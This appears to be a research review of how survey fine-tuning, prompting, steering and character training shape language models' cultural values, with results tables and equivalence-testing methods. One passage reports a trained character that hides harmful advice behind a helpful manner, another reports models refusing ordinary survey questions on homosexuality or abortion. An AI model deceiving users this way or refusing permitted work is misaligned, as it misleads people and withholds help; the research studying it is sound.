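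Some of the collapse could also come from running the models at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time. If 60% of people with a certain profile agree with a statement and the model has learned that proportion exactly, it will still always agree. The models that hadn't been fine-tuned also ran at temperature zero and their answers varied more, but some of that variation was presumably error. Sampling from the fine-tuned models' probabilities would have shown how much disagreement they had learned.

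Higher average alignment can also hide losses for particular groups. Zhang and colleagues looked at the Nigerian group whose answers the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, Qwen2.5's alignment with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6, but three of the other models improved. Only training without Americans and Australians lowered the score for all six models.

### What changed inside the models

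Zhang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning encodes many cultures in too small a part of the network. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that use few independent directions, which may be too few to represent many different sets of opinions.

To look for this, they recorded neuron activity in each layer while the models answered the survey. For each question, they listed the 100 most active neurons per layer, then combined the lists for all the questions. In most cases, fewer than a tenth of the neurons on a model's original list were still on it after fine-tuning. There were usually less than half as many newly active neurons as neurons on the original list, and about a quarter as many for Qwen2.5.

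This is weak evidence about the cause of the flattening. A neuron that drops from 100th to 101st place leaves the list even if its activity has barely changed. A neuron that is active during a question about religion also may not store anything about religion or culture. Fine-tuning on mathematics might replace just as many neurons, but the researchers didn't check. They also didn't switch the neurons off or restore their old activity to see whether the answers changed. They describe the analysis as an interpretation, not causal proof, and it can't show whether training selected an existing character or created a new one.

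### From a base model to a survey-trained one

Ziaei compared the spread of answers across one family of models: the Llama 3.1 70B base model, Tulu 3 (a series of post-trained versions of it), and a version trained on the World Values Survey. Every model received a persona, which the base model got as plain text to complete. The survey training used 15 questions and the test used 6 others, both covering the same 12 countries.

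In the table, a spread of 1 means that simulated people vary as much as real ones. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Stage | Matching answers | Wasserstein distance | Spread | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
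| Preference optimisation | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Survey training, from the preference-optimised version | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

General supervised fine-tuning halved the spread and increased the share of matching answers by only 0.9 points. It also opened a gap between Western and other countries that the base model didn't have. Survey training reduced the spread further, but it raised accuracy by 8.2 points and brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one.

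With a persona in the prompt, the base model had a Wasserstein distance of 0.52, the lowest of all 16 models tested. Its lead over the survey-trained model is well within the margin of error, so it reproduced the overall mix of answers about as well as that model did. It was worse at predicting individuals. Its answers were off by 1.12 scale points on average, compared with 0.78 after survey training, and they varied more than people's answers do.

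Always giving the most common answer to each question achieves 52.6% accuracy, which makes the models' results less impressive. Only four of the 16 models did better, and three of those were trained on the survey. Giving the most common answer in each country achieves 63.2%, and the best model's 57.9% is exactly halfway between the two. A model can therefore become more accurate by moving towards a single answer for each country, while losing the disagreement within that country.

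### The collapse for Nigeria

The survey-trained model matched 60.9% of Nigerian answers, a higher share than for the United Kingdom or the United States. But the spread of its answers was only 0.11 for Nigeria and 0.16 for Ethiopia, compared with 0.87 for the United Kingdom.

The most extreme question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated people in the 11 countries where the survey included it. "Never" was also the most common human answer overall, but on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), Kenyans averaged 3.44 and Nigerians 2.23. GPT-4o also answered "never" every time without any survey training, so training on the survey data can't be the only reason.

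A model that gives one best guess per persona can't be expected to reach a spread of 1, because people with the same persona often disagree and a single guess can't represent them all. Using the full survey, Ziaei estimated that the best possible guesses, the average answers for each persona, would have a spread of about 0.31. The survey-trained model's overall spread was higher, at 0.50, so some of its remaining variation is probably error. For Nigeria, the best guesses would also have a spread of 0.31, but the model produced about a third of that, so it ignored differences that the prompt had described.

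### Why a higher temperature didn't help

Sampling at a higher temperature restored almost none of the disagreement, so the survey-trained model had not simply been giving the top answer from a wide range of probable ones. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1, where a model samples from its unmodified probabilities, only 3.7% of the answers changed. The spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.55 to 0.54. A smaller Qwen model trained in the same way gave much the same result.

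The training method may explain this. Ziaei used direct preference optimisation, with each respondent's own answer as the preferred one and a different answer from someone else as the rejected one. Suppose 60% of people with a certain persona say yes and 40% say no. "Yes" is then the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs, and the loss is lowest when

σ(βΔ) = 0.6

where Δ is the change in the log odds of "yes" against "no". Ziaei set β to 0.05, which gives a Δ of about 8.1. Training would therefore multiply the odds of "yes" by about 3,300. A model that began with even odds would end up saying yes 99.97% of the time. Real training stops well before this point, but it pushes in this direction, and a temperature of 1 can't bring back answers that have almost no probability left.

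Other remedies restored some spread but had drawbacks. Ziaei replaced 5% of the survey-trained model's answers with those of an untrained Qwen model. On the data set aside for this test, this raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36. But the Qwen model's answers matched only 39% of respondents, so much of the added variation may have been noise. Ziaei also asked GPT-4o for the probability of each answer and sampled from those probabilities. The spread rose from 0.61 to 1.34, which is wider than among real people, and the share of matching answers fell from 51.2% to 39.5%.

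### Fine-tuning that keeps disagreement

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on individual answers doesn't have the same bias. If 60% of the training answers are yes, the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a 60% probability. Ziaei's results are consistent with this. When Qwen 3.5 9B was fine-tuned on the survey this way, its spread fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, while its share of matching answers rose from 38.4% to 52.9%.

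Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this more directly. They measured the probability that two answers sampled from the same prompt are identical:

C = Σ p(a)²

C is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, so a 60–40 split gives 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and a model that always says yes gives 1. Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means the model shows too little disagreement. Before training, three of four small models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After training on enough answers from the World Values Survey and two American surveys, all four came close to 1.

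They also proved that this has to happen if the model learns the human distribution well enough:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √D(people‖model)

If training reduces D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, to 0.01, the two values of C can differ by at most 0.1. A model trained on too little data can end up with too much or too little disagreement.

This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning always reduces differences of opinion, and it supports the suspicion that Zhang and colleagues' use of a zero temperature hid some of what their models had learned. But a model can match the amount of disagreement among people without matching their opinions. If 60% of people say yes, a model that says yes 40% of the time has the same C as they do, 0.52.

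Developers can also train a model on the whole distribution of answers, as Cao and colleagues did for countries. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) applies the same approach to groups within a population.

### Training that moves the error to other groups

Many developers train models on each group's most common answer. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, did this for groups in Singapore, such as Malay women or Buddhist men. The training raised the average accuracy of seven small models from 45.0% to 62.4% on combinations of characteristics that were not in the training data. Accuracy was also measured against the most common answer, so a model could score 100% without representing any minority view within a group, a risk that Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

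They also report that training widened the gap between groups in average error. This is true in relative terms, but the absolute gap can shrink, as it did among groups defined by age and ethnicity, where the difference between the largest and smallest error fell from 0.081 to 0.070. The difference grew as a share of the largest error only because all the errors became much smaller.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found a less favourable result when they trained models on the groups that the models represented worst. They tested Gemma 3 12B from the United States, Bielik 11B from Poland and Qwen3 4B from China on one question, how important God is in a person's life on a scale from 1 to 10. The personas described 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They used Slovakia's data in place of Poland's because the survey's seventh wave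 has none for Poland. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's answers, as a share of the largest possible distance.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models did best on its home country, and Qwen, a Chinese model, did worst on China. Bielik and Gemma could have got their low distances for China without knowing much about the country. About half of Chinese respondents answered 1 and the average was 2.8, so a model that always answered 1 would have a distance of (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.20, and Gemma's distance was no lower.

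The five groups furthest from Bielik on the question about God were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the model on those groups' most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. The distance then fell by an average of 16.8% for the five groups, and it also fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups. But it rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, by about 50% on average. After fine-tuning, the five furthest groups were all Chinese, and four of them were made up of people aged 65 or over. Averaged over all 63 groups, the distance rose slightly.

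The same method failed for Qwen. Training on the five groups it matched worst, all Chinese men, increased the distance for four of them and for 16 of the 18 other Chinese groups, but reduced it for 15 of the 17 American groups.

Czolgowski and Iyasele explain Bielik's result as a general shift towards higher numbers, which fits the answers of religious Americans and Slovaks but not those of secular Chinese people. But the shift may have little to do with American culture. Qwen learned from Chinese answers, and its answers for the Chinese groups it got most wrong also moved towards higher numbers. Both models may have learned from the other survey questions to choose higher numbers. Training Bielik on Chinese answers and Qwen on American ones would help distinguish the two explanations, as would testing both models on a question where religious people tend to choose low numbers.

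## Which changes survive a new task, a new language or a contrary instruction?

Two methods can produce the same survey score but different behavior in use. A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before a conversation. Another developer can leave it out, a user can contradict it, and it can lose influence over a long conversation. Changes made by fine-tuning remain in all these cases, but their effect may depend on how closely the situation resembles the training. For example, a model trained to answer survey questions as Thai respondents do may not reflect Thai values when it gives advice about a wedding.

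In the most thorough comparison, fine-tuned characters survived contrary instructions better than prompted or steered ones, but the characters were personalities rather than national cultures. There is less evidence on cultural training, and it is less favourable, particularly when the task changes.

### Telling the model to drop its character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 characters each to three small post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters included a sarcastic, a poetic, an over-apologetic and a loving assistant, and one that hid harmful advice behind a helpful manner. Each character began as a "constitution" of about ten handwritten first-person statements.

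What the researchers call character training had two stages. In the first, distillation, a larger model read the constitution in its system prompt and answered questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without the constitution, and the researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the larger model's answers. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on these texts and conversations with supervised fine-tuning.

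One study compared four methods: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering, distillation alone, and full character training. The main test used 500 ordinary user prompts with an added instruction to drop the character. The eight instructions included "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" and "Only respond in a way that feels most like you". Others asked for a neutral tone or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

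A classifier then guessed which of the 11 characters had written each response. Each model had its own classifier, trained on responses from all four methods without the contrary instructions. A character counted as surviving those instructions if the classifier could still identify it.

Models prompted to play a character often went back to being the usual helpful assistant. Steered characters held up much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Distillation and full character training had the highest average scores, and full training did better than distillation alone.

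In a second test, the original model answered a question in its normal style, and a fine-tuned version gave the next answer when the user said "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score on that second answer, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.09. The other rows show how often a language model judged the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of another method.

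| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognised, distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character recognised, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The coherence results may overstate how coherent the trained models are, because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the in-character answers used in distillation. It could give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

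The contrary instructions also had different implications for prompted and trained models. Asking a prompted model to respond as itself most naturally means that it should ignore the system prompt, but a model trained to be sarcastic can follow the same instruction and stay sarcastic. These instructions are therefore a good test of whether training changed the default, but a weaker test of whether the character persists when an instruction directly contradicts it. "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY" does contradict it, so a model that stays sarcastic is disobeying the user. The same persistence in a national model could annoy users who ask for a foreign point of view.

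It is also uncertain how far the results apply to values. Maiya and colleagues write that character training changes "manner over content". The original Llama refused to say where to buy steroids, and the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions also refused, each in its own style. A classifier can recognise sarcasm from a few words, but it would have to recognise a Thai view of divorce mostly from what the answer recommends.

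Some deeper preferences did change. Maiya and colleagues told the models to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which, and had a judge identify the choice. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. They report little effect on general abilities, though Qwen's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with both benign characters they checked.

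How strongly a character resists change seems to depend on the model and the character. Interconnects, a newsletter by one of the co-authors, describes Qwen's built-in personality as harder to edit out than those of Llama or Gemma. *Character training side effects* tested each of three trained characters with three prompts. A model trained to be loving was less affected by the prompts than the same model trained to be malicious. In that experiment, prompting had a similar effect to training, but with somewhat stronger side effects.

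### Moving from chat to other work

A character can survive a contrary instruction but still weaken when the task changes. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a forum post, tested ten of Maiya and colleagues' characters with the same classifiers. In ordinary chat, the scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma, close to the original results. When the models worked as agents, calling tools in a loop to carry out a task and then sending an email, the scores on the email text fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

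Training still had some effect, since distillation alone scored 0.18 to 0.26 while the original models were near chance. A follow-up in which the models drafted the email without the tools showed that most of the drop came from the agent setting and a smaller part from the email format. The classifiers were trained on chat responses, so they may also have missed some signs of character in an email. The test didn't include a character given in the system prompt, which would have stayed in the model's input throughout the task and might have done better.

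### Survey training on another task

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on survey answers helps it recognise what people in a culture find offensive. They used World Values Survey data to train a separate set of LoRA weights for each of ten cultures, including Korean, Turkish and Arabic (represented by Iraq and Jordan). The test contained 68,607 texts in the cultures' languages.

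The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 score of 23.8 out of 100 when the prompt described it as a chatbot from the country. Survey training raised the score to 27.2. The post-trained version, which is the one people use, scored about 30 with the prompt and 28.0 after survey training, so the prompt worked at least as well as the training.

Even the base model's gain may have little to do with culture, because survey training also reduced its share of unusable answers from 20.1% to 14.7%. In the post-trained version, that share fell from 21.2% to 10.8% but the score did not improve, which suggests that its usable answers became less accurate.

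If the training had taught the models about particular cultures, the Korean weights should have done best on Korean texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues measured this with a distinctiveness score. M(i, j) is the F1 score of the weights for culture i on texts from culture j, and n is the number of cultures:

distinctiveness = (1/n) Σᵢ M(i, i) / maxⱼ M(j, i)

If the Korean weights score 30 on Korean texts and the best of the ten sets of weights scores 40, Korea's ratio is 0.75. The average ratio for the post-trained Llama was 0.76, so the weights matched to a culture were often not the best ones for its texts.

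A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because if training had no effect, all ten sets of weights would perform identically and the formula would give a perfect 1. Qwen2.5 7B's score of 0.92 could mean that its cultures were well separated or that the ten sets hardly differed.

The researchers then added Wikipedia articles and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them. The last column gives the F1 score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

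| Model and training data | Distinctiveness | Offensive language | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, norms | 0.85 | 38.4 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, survey and norms | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, norms | 0.79 | 37.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, survey and norms | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
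| Gemma 2 9B, all three | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, norms | 0.91 | 48.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, survey and norms | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all three | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

(The paper gives Llama's survey-only score for offensive language as 28.0 in one place and 29.6 in another.)

Adding norms to the survey data made the cultures more distinct in all three models, but only Llama became much better at recognising offensive language. In Gemma and Qwen, adding Wikipedia as well made the cultures less distinct than they were with survey data alone. The benefit therefore came from the descriptions of norms, not from more cultural text in general. This makes sense because a model can't learn which remark about someone's mother is an insult from a survey answer about the importance of family, but it might from a description of a family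 visit.

Survey training lowered the post-trained Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 45.4 to 42.8. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this knowledge interference, but the models may not have forgotten much. Gemma scored only 8.1 after training on norms alone, while guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25. A model that had lost its knowledge could still guess, so Gemma had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. The researchers also suspect that the training weakened instruction following. Gemma scored 55.2 when trained on both norms and survey data.

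Survey answers are a weak guide to people's behaviour too. Yao and colleagues compared participants' questionnaires with the values they ranked highest in concrete situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a participant would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction on questions about law and rights, but well below it on personal life choices. A language model translated participants' own value terms into the questionnaire's categories, which probably added some error. Still, a model that matched a country's survey answers exactly could have little basis for advising its people as they would advise each other.

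### Training in one language and testing in another

Training changes weights that a model uses in every language, so its effects can spread well beyond the language of the data. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) were the first to study this for cultural values, in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*. They fine-tuned mT5, a small multilingual base model, on sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They then asked it 237 questions adapted from the World Values Survey, in 13 languages including Farsi and Korean. The questions named no country, so the model gave its default answers.

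Training on 2,000 sentences from the Bible or the Quran changed 9% to 43% of the answers, depending on the languages involved. Sentences from Wikipedia or news articles changed 7% to 35%. Only 14% of the changes occurred with just one training language, so most changes may reflect further training in general rather than Korean or Russian values. The model also had to choose between two words, such as "important" and "unimportant", so a tiny shift in probability could reverse an answer.

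Training on one language tended to make answers more alike across languages. Training on all four together kept them more distinct and made the similarities between languages more like those between the corresponding countries. The match with human answers remained poor throughout.

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) later trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 3B to be more left-wing or more right-wing, using English party manifestos. They used direct preference optimisation to teach the models which statements to agree with, then tested them on 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

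The English training moved opinions in all five languages by nearly the same amount. Phi showed no significant differences between languages afterwards, and Llama showed one, on the welfare state after right-wing training. Weeber and colleagues note that this differs from the more varied pattern Choenni and colleagues found, perhaps because all five languages are Western or because politics differs from culture.

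Training in English can also improve prompted answers in other languages. Liu and colleagues trained their models on English conversations, then asked survey questions in the target countries' own languages, using GPT-4 to translate the questions and prompts. Overall, the models' answers matched people's answers better than before training. Qwen2.5 7B, which had not improved in English, gained 1.4 percentage points in matching answers.

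Transfer between languages is convenient for a developer with only English data, but it is a problem for one who wants a single model to express Thai values in Thai and Swedish values in Swedish, because Thai training could change the Swedish answers too. Prompting avoids this problem because the developer can use a different prompt for each country.

### Open-ended writing

Weeber and colleagues also asked their models for opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation. The left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning summaries and the right-trained ones generally the least, so the effect of the training carried over from agreeing with statements to writing text. But almost all the models still leaned left, including those trained on right-wing positions.

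Eren and colleagues warn that even if a cultural prompt shortens the distance on the cultural map, it may not lead to suitable behaviour in open-ended writing or long conversations. The closest test is the Indian writing study, in which Sarvam-M suggested mostly foreign foods and celebrities until an instruction identified the user as Indian. The study did not give the same instruction to Mistral, which Sarvam-M was built from, so it can't separate the benefit of the training from that of the prompt.

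### Long conversations

A prompt's effect can weaken even if nobody contradicts it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models drift from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation and eventually return to their default behaviour. One explanation is that the system prompt has less influence on each new word as the conversation gets longer.

A trained default can drift too. In simulated conversations, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models' activations moved from those of their usual assistant character. They stayed close during coding and writing but moved away in conversations about therapy and philosophy. Questions about family, death or faith are more like these conversations than like coding. However, these measurements don't show whether the models' opinions changed.

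*CulSTAR* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested culture more directly, using 500 scenarios set in ten East and Southeast Asian regions, each with requirements such as a taboo or a ritual rule. A simulated user revealed the situation gradually over as many as 20 turns, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each reply respected the requirements that applied. The first two columns of figures show how often replies did so. The last two estimate how often a requirement went five relevant turns without a violation.

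| Model | Respected, English | Respected, local language | Five turns, English | Five turns, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.5% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 21.9% | 13.6% |
| SEA-LION v4 8B | 64.0% | 64.3% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CulSTAR | 75.3% | 76.9% | 53.1% | 40.6% |

SEA-LION, the regional model, did no better than Qwen. Zheng and colleagues also tested CulFiT, a method that trains a model to give culturally suitable single responses. In English, CulFiT led Llama to respect more of the requirements but also to contradict them more often. In local-language conversations, it made Llama worse on all seven measures of consistency.

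CulSTAR did better by having the model keep written notes on the user's background and requirements, which it updated and reread at every turn. In local languages, the notes and brief training in using them raised Llama's five-turn figure from 13.6% to 38.4%. Reinforcement learning added only another 2.2 points, though it did more to reduce direct contradictions. Keeping the relevant text in the model's context evidently accounts for much of the benefit, so repeating a cultural prompt might also make its effect fade more slowly.

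These scenarios test whether a model respects a user's customs, not which values it expresses. They also left the model to infer some requirements, so a violation could mean that it never inferred the custom rather than that it stopped following it.

Researchers do not yet seem to have compared cultural prompting, activation steering and cultural fine-tuning in the same long conversations, on the same requests for advice or under the same contrary instructions. Such a test should also measure which changes a user can't undo. For example, if training on survey data has flattened differences of opinion, as Zhang and colleagues found, a user's prompt can't reverse that change in the weights.

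## Can survey scores show that two methods moved a model equally?

Survey scores can show that two methods moved a model about equally, but only if researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule out a difference that large. Similar averages aren't enough. The scores may depend on how the questions are laid out, and some scoring formulas give the same score to very different answers.

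### Changing the layout but not the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind survey studies of language models. Stability means that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when a question's format changes but its meaning doesn't. Extrapolability means that if a model matches a culture on a few issues, it will also match it on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture do.

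One study tested stability by asking five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA without naming a country. It reversed the order of the options and, separately, asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. Every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. On a four-option question, 0.114 is about a third of a step.

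They also looked for values the models expressed indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Preferences could range from −1 to 1. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of up to 0.770, and changing the model's role from hiring manager to career coach or applicant had an effect of up to 0.367. Changing the number of rating points between four, five and six had an effect of at most 0.088. Of the 24 effects they tested, 14 were statistically significant.

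Some of these changes aren't trivial, since an applicant may have good reasons to prefer a different letter than a hiring manager would. A different answer is harder to justify when the options are reversed.

Format effects can distort a comparison between two methods when one method depends on the format more than the other. If reversing the options raises both scores by four points, the difference between them stays the same. But the effect may not be equal. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, for instance, matched people less well on trained questions when the options were reversed. Equal scores in one format should therefore hold in several others before anyone relies on them.

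### Extrapolating and steering

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by fewer. With only a few dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result reflects cultures more than models. Each model also answered for only 13 of the countries, which mixes differences between models with differences between countries. Still, two methods that score equally on questions about family could easily differ on questions about politics.

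To test steerability, Khan and colleagues compared prompted models' answers with those of people in 15 countries. With a handwritten prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. When a program optimised the prompt on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a culture than a prompted model is.

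The ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because the models ran at temperature zero. A model that always gives a country's most common answer at that setting can appear far from the country's average, as it can on the cultural map.

The 6.14 figure is also suspiciously high. If two countries typically differ by 0.11 to 0.16 on a question, picking answers at random would give a ratio of only about 2 to 4. Something besides a poor grasp of culture may have contributed, perhaps a scale that the models read backwards. The large improvement from a better prompt also suggests this. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

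### Tone, refusals and a model with no position

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models the cultural map's ten questions. They used 30 English prompts that named no country, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. A friendly prompt might invite the model to share its honest thoughts, while a combative one told it to answer "directly and decisively".

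Tone alone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, but Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. For comparison, naming the country brought GPT-4o 0.85 units closer to the countries' positions on average. Mistral was the extreme case, but a study that tested a prompted model in one tone and a fine-tuned model in another could mistake a large effect of tone for a difference between the two methods.

To see which answers were reliable, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

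ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) / variation between models

On the importance of God, for example, Gemma 2 2B's answers had a standard deviation of 1.62 between runs and 1.52 between prompts. These add up to 3.14, which is 1.65 times the standard deviation between the models' average answers (1.90). This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions.

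A model's position can still be meaningful when the ratio is above 1. The ratio applies to a single run, and averaging over ten prompts, as Tao and colleagues did, removes much of the noise. The denominator is the variation between models, not countries, so if all twelve models gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even though the Western lean was clear. The ratio is more useful as a warning against ranking similar models.

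Two models couldn't be placed on the map because it needs an answer to all ten questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT 7B, which was trained further on Arabic text, gave none about national pride.

Nguyen and Ahmad treat these gaps as refusals, and suggest that safety training blocks the questions on which cultures differ most. This is plausible for Llama but less so for AceGPT, which gave a usable answer about happiness for only 6 of the 30 prompts. Happiness is hardly a sensitive subject, so AceGPT may often have failed to answer in the required format rather than refused. It also gave five usable answers about national pride in ten runs at a higher temperature.

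As an illustration, they replaced the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This put AceGPT closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby, but they don't consider this position valid.

### Does the Western lean come from the questionnaire?

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including four from China, were on the self-expression side. They think the Western lean comes less from training data than from how researchers have given models the survey, asking ten questions in English and reducing the answers to two coordinates.

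AceGPT can't support this claim, because it has no position that could show whether it has an Arab leaning. The Chinese models offer some support, but training for a Chinese market may not have given them Chinese values. The survey can register other answers, since GPT-4o came close to Jordan's position when the prompt named the country.

People who think the lean is real can also point to results from other instruments. Agarwal and colleagues used a different set of questions and found an American tilt in global models' defaults. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a study that didn't use a survey, in which Naous and colleagues (2024) swapped culturally specific terms in texts and found that even Arabic models defaulted to a Western framing when prompted in Arabic.

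In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's survey to five American and five Chinese models in 20 languages. After a correction for how unusual each country's values are, the models matched the United States best of 20 countries, by a wide margin. The prompts named a country, so the result shows that the models were best at imitating Americans, not that they answered like Americans by default.

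The Western lean doesn't appear in every test. Luther and Brown tested GPT-4 with Hofstede's survey and found its default answers closest to Iran's. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models favoured autonomy and Chinese ones harmony, a difference that the cultural map had not shown. Many widely used models probably do lean Western, but the size and exact position of the lean depend a good deal on the test.

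### Why finding no difference isn't enough

Suppose a study compares a prompt with fine-tuning and finds no statistically significant difference. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that this result means only that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero. The same data might be equally unsurprising if the true difference were five points. A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two methods.

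The same mistake is common when developers compress a model and report that it works as well as before. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims and found that none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

Two averages can also be similar because opposite differences cancel out. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of answers were right only in the first version and 8.5% only in the second. The same can happen with cultural scores. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned model and their cross-cultural prompt averaged 67.29 and 67.50, but the fine-tuned model scored 3.0 points higher than the prompt for the United States and 3.7 points lower for Ethiopia.

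### Testing for equivalence

Equivalence testing comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The usual procedure, described in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, is then to run two one-sided tests. The researcher uses one to try to reject the possibility that the first method is better by at least the margin, and the other to try to reject the possibility that it is worse by at least that much.

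With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Naming the country raises a model's score by about 10 points out of 100, and a developer decides before testing that a difference of less than 2 points between prompting and fine-tuning would not matter. For each country, the developer subtracts the prompted model's score from the fine-tuned model's. Four possible studies might then give these results:

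| Invented study | Countries | Average difference | Standard deviation | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −1.3 to 2.5 | −1.7 to 2.9 |
| B | 36 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 1.6 |
| C | 36 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| D | 36 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 1.4 to 3.4 |

In study B, the standard error is 3.0 / √36 = 0.5, and the 90% interval is 0.6 ± 1.69 × 0.5. This interval lies entirely between −2 and 2, so the two methods are equivalent by the developer's standard. Study A found the same average difference, and its 95% interval also includes zero, but its 90% interval extends beyond 2. Study A therefore can't show that the methods differ or that they are equivalent.

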